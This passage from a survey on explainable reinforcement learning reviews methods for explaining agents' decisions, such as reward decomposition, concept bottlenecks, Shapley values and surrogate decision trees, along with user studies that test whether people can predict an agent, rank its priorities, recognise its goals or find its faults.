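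The combining function can use even a perfect prediction as a code for something else. If only one corridor leads to a battery use of exactly 5.6, the function could learn a special value for that number, regardless of how battery use normally affects reward. The task leakage score would be zero, because the true total battery use identifies the corridor just as well as the prediction does.

A direct test would replace the predictions with totals from simulated runs and check whether the agent's choices are as good as before. If they were worse, the combining function was probably relying on errors in the predictions. Lin and colleagues ran simulations to measure prediction error, but a small average error does not show whether the combining function uses the remaining error. The leakage studies above do not settle this either, because they do not include ESP.

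### Overwriting concepts in a Go agent

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) overwrote the concepts of an agent that plays Go on a 7-by-7 board. The method, PRISM, starts with an ordinary trained agent and freezes its encoder, the part of the network that turns the board into 128 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts positions from the agent's games into 64 groups, which Pravetz calls concepts. A new policy learns to play with only the current position's concept as input. For an agent trained with PPO, the new policy won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

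In each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the concept with five others in turn, making 2,500 overrides. These changed the chosen move 69.4% of the time. In the median position, four of the five overrides changed the move, but in some positions the move rarely changed, perhaps because few moves were available.

The policy's only information about the board is the concept and which moves are legal, so the architecture already guaranteed that the move depended on the concept. The 69.4% therefore measures how often two concepts lead to different moves in the same position, and it would have been zero if the concepts had no effect on the policy's moves.

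Pravetz also tested how much each concept mattered to winning by playing a random legal move whenever that concept came up. The agent won every game without this change. The four concepts with the largest effects were:

| Concept removed | How often it came up | Win rate over 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Removing any one of the other 60 concepts lowered the win rate by less than 5 percentage points. C47 came up twice as often as C16 but mattered far less, so how often the agent uses a concept is a poor guide to its importance. Pravetz also reports that removing three of the concepts improved the win rate, which is impossible if it was already 100%.

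The win rates are also hard to interpret because an agent evidently does not need to tell positions apart to beat this opponent. One of the other agents, which learned by imitating GnuGo, put every position it met into a single group, so its policy had the same preferred move whatever was on the board. It still won 98% of its games. The result for C16 shows that random moves in those positions lose games, but a different fixed move might have won them.

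The same problem affects PRISM's main purpose, which is to transfer a policy from one agent to another by matching their concepts. Two of six transfers clearly succeeded, with win rates of 69.5% and 76.4%. For the first of these pairs, the win rate without matching was only 9.2%. But a faulty matching that sent every concept to the same one won 97.2%, and random matchings won from 0% to 96%.

PRISM's concepts also have no human meaning so far. C16 is only a cluster number, and Pravetz leaves describing the concepts in words to future work. Without names, there is no label accuracy to check, and telling a person that the agent moved because of C16 would explain very little. The groups also depend partly on chance. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the groupings scored 0.214, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance agreement. Another measure was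 higher, at 0.587, so the groupings shared some structure.

PRISM failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the PPO agent's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes this to the grouping of frames, since frames in the same group can need opposite moves depending on which way the ball is travelling. The bottleneck did block information from reaching the policy, including information the policy needed.

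### Overwriting a number and changing the world

Overwriting a number inside an agent tests only the part of the network after it, which in ESP is the combining function. The robot with weights of 15 for delivery and −0.5 for battery use predicted 0.8 for delivery and 4 for battery use if it went straight on, which gave an action value of 10. For turning off, it predicted 0.5 and 2, which gave 6.5.

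An experimenter can test whether a difference between two predictions decides the action by making the predictions equal. If the battery prediction is 4 for both actions, turning off is worth 5.5 and the robot still goes straight on. If the delivery prediction is 0.5 for both, going straight on is worth 5.5 and the robot turns off. The choice in this state is therefore decided by the difference in predicted delivery, not battery use. The experiment would give the same result even if the delivery predictions were completely wrong.

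Testing the whole agent requires changing its environment. Suppose the building's owner adds a ramp to the route straight ahead, so that the route now uses 12 units of battery. With an accurate prediction, going straight on would be worth 15 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 12 = 6, and the robot would turn off that route. If it goes straight on anyway and its battery prediction is still close to 4, the GVF network has not responded to the ramp, even though the combining function would have used a correct prediction.

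A change to the world may affect several things at once. The ramp might also slow the robot and make delivery less likely, so it would be unclear which prediction caused a change of route. Overwriting one number avoids this problem but can create combinations that never occur in reality, such as a steep climb that uses no power. Verghese and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar combinations are one reason partial corrections do harm. The modified Pong games changed the world without overwriting the agent's internal numbers.

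### Explaining an agent without rebuilding it

Many agents have no named quantities to overwrite, but a post-hoc method can still explain these agents. It does not require anyone to choose features before training, and it cannot make the agent perform worse because the explanation plays no part in the agent's choices.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train extra models called influence predictors beside an agent. Each one learns about a single source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. The method needs no other features, but someone must still divide the reward into sources, and the models must have access to the agent's experience during training. The basic version learns from the target

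$$U_c(s,a)=|r_c|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward from source $c$. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive amount of influence. As in HRA, each predictor takes its own maximum, so it evaluates a policy that pursues only that source. For stairs, a high value means that the agent could soon reach the stairs if it headed for them, which is different from a forecast that it will fall.

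The system answers questions such as why the agent didn't go up by simulating the agent's path and the path the user had in mind, then comparing the influences along them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the predictors matched the agent in a small grid world. Choosing the action for which positive influence minus negative influence was largest matched the agent's action 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the same influences reached 76%. Agreement was higher where an influence was strong, rising above 90% at the highest thresholds.

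Part of the mismatch may come from the discount factors, which were 0.5 for the predictors and 0.99 for the agent. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value for the agent but only 0.1% for a predictor.

The predictors did much better in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools to reach a diamond. This time, they learned values from the agent's own experience, using the agent's algorithm and settings. Over nine runs of one agent on one map, the sum of their values differed from the agent's value estimates by 3.13% on average. As with reward decomposition, the separate values should add up to the total if they describe the same policy, so this result suggests that they described the same policy.

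The close match is weaker evidence that each individual predictor is accurate. Collecting the diamond earned 50 points, while other achievements were worth at most 1, so a predictor for wood could be badly wrong without changing the total much. The match also does not show that the influences determine the agent's actions, because the agent never receives them.

### Shapley values for a forecast and for an action

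Shapley values can divide credit for an agent's forecast or its action among the features of the current state. Beechey and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of explanation.

Suppose the robot carries either a valuable or a cheap parcel, and the aisle is either obstructed or clear. All four combinations are equally common. The robot takes the bypass whenever the aisle is obstructed, whatever it is carrying. With a valuable parcel, it forecasts a reward of 10 if the aisle is clear and 8 if it is obstructed. With a cheap parcel, it forecasts 4 if the aisle is clear and 2 if it is obstructed. The average forecast is 6.

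With a valuable parcel and an obstructed aisle, Shapley values explain the forecast of 8 as the average of 6, plus 3 for the parcel, minus 1 for the obstruction. The parcel is the main reason for the forecast. The probability of taking the bypass is 1 in this state and 0.5 on average, and Shapley values attribute the whole difference to the obstruction. Anyone who used the explanation of the forecast to understand the robot's route would therefore look at the wrong feature.

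Explaining the action directly has its own difficulty, because a policy normally needs the whole state as input. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use a solution from earlier work, including that of Beechey and colleagues. To find the policy's output when it knows only some features, they average it over the states the agent visits that share those features:

$$v(C)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

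Here $s_C$ contains the known features and $\pi(a\mid s')$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s'$. The average includes only states that occur, but it can give credit to features that the agent ignores. If valuable parcels always go out when the aisle is obstructed, and cheap ones when it is clear, then the parcel's value is enough to predict the route. Each feature gets half the credit even though changing the parcel would never change the robot's choice, so a Shapley value calculated this way cannot replace an intervention.

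### Surrogate policies and action agreement

A surrogate policy is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates an agent. Qian and colleagues recorded the states their trained agents visited and the actions they took, then fitted decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression to these records as surrogates. They also calculated Shapley values but did not use them to fit the surrogates. Their fidelity score is the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action.

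In Lunar Lander, the surrogates of one DQN agent show how little this score can reveal about play:

| Surrogate | Same action as the agent | Return, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The surrogate that agreed with the agent more often earned less than half of the agent's return, and the other earned almost twice as much. Action agreement counts every disagreement equally, although firing the wrong engine just above the ground can matter far more than doing so high in the air. A surrogate's mistakes can also take it into states that the agent never visited, where nobody has measured agreement.

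Because of results like these, Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for replacing the agent. But a surrogate with a return of 198.4% plays so much better than the agent that it must be doing something different, so it may not explain how the agent chooses its actions.

High agreement between a tree and an agent can also be uninformative. In both Atari games tested, one of the agents took the same action in every recorded state, so a tree with no branches matched it perfectly. In the other cases, the printed trees stop after three levels of decisions, but the fidelity and return scores are for the full trees. Each printed tree is therefore a simplified version of a model that only imitates the agent.

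## What people could do with the explanations, 2019 to 2025

Overwriting a quantity can show that an agent uses it, but not that a person can learn anything from seeing it. Lin and colleagues judged ESP's charts themselves rather than testing them on other people. Only 16 of the 74 papers in the field that Milani and colleagues reviewed included a user study. The studies most relevant to action values tested reward bars and forecasts of future reward.

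### Predicting and describing an agent from its reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most participants had played strategy games.

In the study's game, the agent controls a tank that must attack one of four objects, one in each quadrant around it. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or a friendly object takes damage. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. Attacking a large fort may therefore earn more points now but shorten the tank's life. The agent added up six reward components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

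The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the game, one also saw reward bars for every action, one saw heat maps of the objects that most affected each component's value, and one saw both the bars and the heat maps. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation their group received, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

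The researchers scored these descriptions on four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They made small adjustments for further insights and mistakes. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw none (p = 0.005), and the published analysis implies an average lead of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. When the groups were pooled, people who had seen reward bars scored higher on average than people who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that heat maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

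The scoring may have favoured people who saw the bars, because the tutorial described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which hints at one of the four ideas. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars, but some of those 36 may have learned this from the tutorial.

No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions, and no group was consistently best. The reward bars seemed to help when an enemy tank was on the map. Most people expected the agent to protect a friendly city by attacking the tank, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. At all three such decisions, both groups with reward bars predicted better than both groups without them. None of the six reward components was about tanks, which may explain why the agent ignored them and how people noticed this. At another decision, everyone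 who had seen only the bars was wrong, perhaps because the choice depended on the health of the agent's own tank.

More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Six components for each of four actions make 24 bars, not counting any heat maps. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw reward bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than people who saw only heat maps.

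The bars also contained an error that participants could have found. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values for friendly damage reflected the random attacks on friends it made while exploring. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friend if it had another option, but it still predicted large penalties for doing so. Juozapaitis and colleagues objected to Sarsa for this reason. Only eight participants mentioned the problem in their final descriptions. All eight had seen the bars, and they made up roughly one in eight of those who had. The rest either missed the error or did not write about it.

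### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people online which rewards an agent prioritised. One study, with 127 participants, used Highway, a driving simulation whose agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-most lane. The other, with 159 participants, used Ms. Pac-Man agents that prioritised normal pills, power pills or ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants chose the one the agent prioritised or answered that it prioritised neither.

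Since nobody can review everything an agent does, the researchers also tested two ways of choosing what to show. Some participants saw randomly sampled states, and others saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states where the choice of action matters a lot. In Highway, these were states with a large gap between the best and worst action values. In Ms. Pac-Man, where several actions are redundant, they were states with a large gap between the best and second-best. Within each group, some people saw still images with reward bars and the rest saw short videos without bars.

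Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, where it improved the answers of people who watched videos. Adding it to reward bars made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped with agents whose priorities were close. One Highway agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Ms. Pac-Man agent valued ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. For these two agents, the success rates were:

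| What participants saw | Highway agent | Ms. Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of random states | 18% | 12% |
| Videos chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

The difference between 44% and 55% is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures overlap.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the task may have favored reward bars, since people had to rank the same rewards that the bars displayed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars show. The Highway result is more convincing because people's answers could be judged against the rewards used in training, independently of the action values.

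The agents learned with HRA, whose components can overstate how much of each reward the agent will collect. Participants only had to get the order right, so their success is weak evidence that the values were accurate.

### Recognising a goal from a forecast

In their 2025 user study, Towers and colleagues asked whether people could tell what an agent was trying to do. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards:

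- **Eat dots:** 1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 for each pill or ghost.
- **Survive:** 0.5 for each time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each time step alive.

The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered 16 questions. A question showed a game state and one explanation of an agent's decision, and the participant picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Every participant saw four kinds of explanation, with four questions for each:

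- a video of what the agent did after a similar situation in its training
- a temporal reward summary, which used text and a chart to show the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

The last two columns of this table combine the answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident".

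| Explanation | Accuracy | Share of answers given confidently | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Temporal reward summary | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Action description | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Videos were the only explanation that did clearly better than guessing for every goal. They worked best for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the hunter. With videos, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with nine for the temporal summaries and about five expected from guessing.

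People given the temporal summaries correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but they averaged about 30% for the other three goals, which is close to chance. Only this agent had negative rewards, so the sign of the forecast was enough to identify it, yet about half the answers were still wrong. The other forecasts were all positive, so people had to tell them apart by relating the size and timing of the rewards to each goal. Few people seem to have worked out that an agent rewarded for surviving should expect a steady 0.5 at each step, whereas one that eats dots should expect 1 whenever it reaches a dot.

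The action descriptions also did well for one goal, survival, at 46.5%. But people chose survival in 144 of 400 answers, whatever the agent was doing, so some of that success came from a general preference for that answer. Towers and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to believe an agent would try to die. With heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. A heat map shows what influenced an action, but not whether the agent's goal was to reach or avoid it.

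People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only for the videos. Apart from five answers marked "very unconfident", accuracy for the videos rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. For action descriptions, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time, less often than random guesses would be. For the temporal summaries, confidence had little relation to accuracy.

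The study had no group without an explanation and no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants reported being confused by the task or the explanations. The most successful explanation showed only how the agent behaved, not its values, so the result does not show that people need to see an agent's values to recognise its goal.

### What people say and what they can do

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by asking people whether they understood it or found it satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these answers show what people think of an explanation but not whether it works. The answers may also depend on who the participants are and how the researcher words the questions, which makes studies hard to repeat or compare.

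They propose first deciding what an explanation is for, then measuring whether people can use it for that purpose. If the purpose is to find faults in an agent, researchers could, for example, ask people to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or say what would have to change in a situation for it to act differently. If the purpose is to work alongside an agent, researchers could measure the team's score or how often the partners get in each other's way.

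Asking people to predict an agent's next action is easy to score, but an agent may take thousands of actions, and knowing the next one may reveal little about its overall goal. An explanation that mentions the action would also give away the answer, a problem Anderson and colleagues avoided by collecting each prediction before they showed the explanation. Asking people to identify the agent's goal is closer to what a developer needs to know, but researchers must train several agents with different rewards, and the explanation cannot name the goal.

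In the user studies, people's opinions of the explanations did not reliably match how accurately they answered. Septon and colleagues found that people answered more accurately with reward bars than with videos but were no more confident or satisfied. In the goal study, people rated their understanding of the action descriptions at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.56 for videos, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the descriptions. They rated the temporal summaries lowest, at 3.01, even though their accuracy with them was the second highest.

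Gyevnar and Towers would still ask people for their opinions, because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can also show when an explanation has made them sure of a wrong answer, which may be worse than giving them no explanation.

They also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. The goal study included such descriptions as one of its four explanations. Compared with this kind of baseline, the temporal summaries improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

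### Whether the explanations help people find faults

None of these studies asked people to find a fault and compared their success with and without an accurate account of the agent's values. The closest evidence for reward bars is that eight people noticed the Sarsa error. Recognising a goal is a different skill from finding a fault, because an agent can pursue the right goal and still make a serious mistake, as the Tug of War agent did when it left its bottom base undefended.

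The three researchers who designed ESP later helped study how people find faults in a different Tug of War agent. This agent builds a search tree, predicting the state of the game after each possible pair of moves by the two players. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) showed parts of the tree to 65 people who had played strategy games but had no training in AI. Participants watched the agent lose a game and looked for errors in its reasoning at two decisions. The tree contained ten known faults, based on real errors that the researchers had sometimes exaggerated. In one, the agent predicted that a building would produce two new Immortals in a round, though it can produce only one.

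About half the participants followed a structured review adapted from a US Army method for learning from training exercises. For each decision, they wrote down what had happened, why, and what they would change. These participants found 23% of the faults on average, compared with 8% for the others. Both groups saw the same tree, so the experiment shows that the review helped but not whether the tree did.

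*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same research group, compared two kinds of explanation. Eleven people saw a search tree, and another 11 saw an explanation that did not look ahead. Those who saw the tree made nine fault reports based on the explanation, and the others made four. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that seeing predicted futures helps.

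Experts can do better, especially with tools. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), AI researchers found faults in a Tug of War agent's tree even where its chosen move looked reasonable. *Beyond Value* (2022) reports that developers wrote queries to search an agent's predictions for states that break the game's rules. In one lost game, one query found 663 predicted states with soldiers on the field but no buildings to produce them. A similar query could have caught the ESP agent's prediction of a negative number of surviving soldiers without anyone reading a chart.

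Researchers could test whether accurate values matter by giving an agent a known fault and showing one group of people values confirmed by simulation, a second group values with errors, and a third group no values. If the first two groups found the fault equally often, accuracy would not have mattered for that task. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used part of this design to test explanations consisting of game images altered to change an agent's action. Non-experts judged which of two agents was malfunctioning and how, then answered again after seeing 20 explanations.

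### Missing studies of ESP and concept-based agents

A limited search of work up to 2026, which included no separate search for ESP studies, found no user study of an ESP agent or of an agent with a concept bottleneck. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, observes that researchers promise interpretable models but "rarely test this in human studies".

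The results for reward bars may not carry over to these agents. An ESP chart can have far more bars than the six per action that people struggled with in 2019, and none of the studies above tested using the minimal sufficient explanation to shorten it. Concepts describe the present scene instead of future reward, so people would have to use them differently.

A related system, described in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), wrote descriptions of images by following rules expressed in ordinary language. Twenty people rebuilt the images faster and more accurately from its descriptions than from those written by a version without the rules. The rules made the system's output more useful, but participants did not have to explain or predict its decisions.

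The human study that Qian and colleagues designed in 2026 comes closer to testing an explanation. Participants see a state from an Atari game and a surrogate policy, and work out which action the policy gives for that state. This tests whether people can read the surrogate, but not whether they understand the original agent. In a second task, participants watch clips of the agent and the surrogate and rate how much they trust each one, which again measures opinion.
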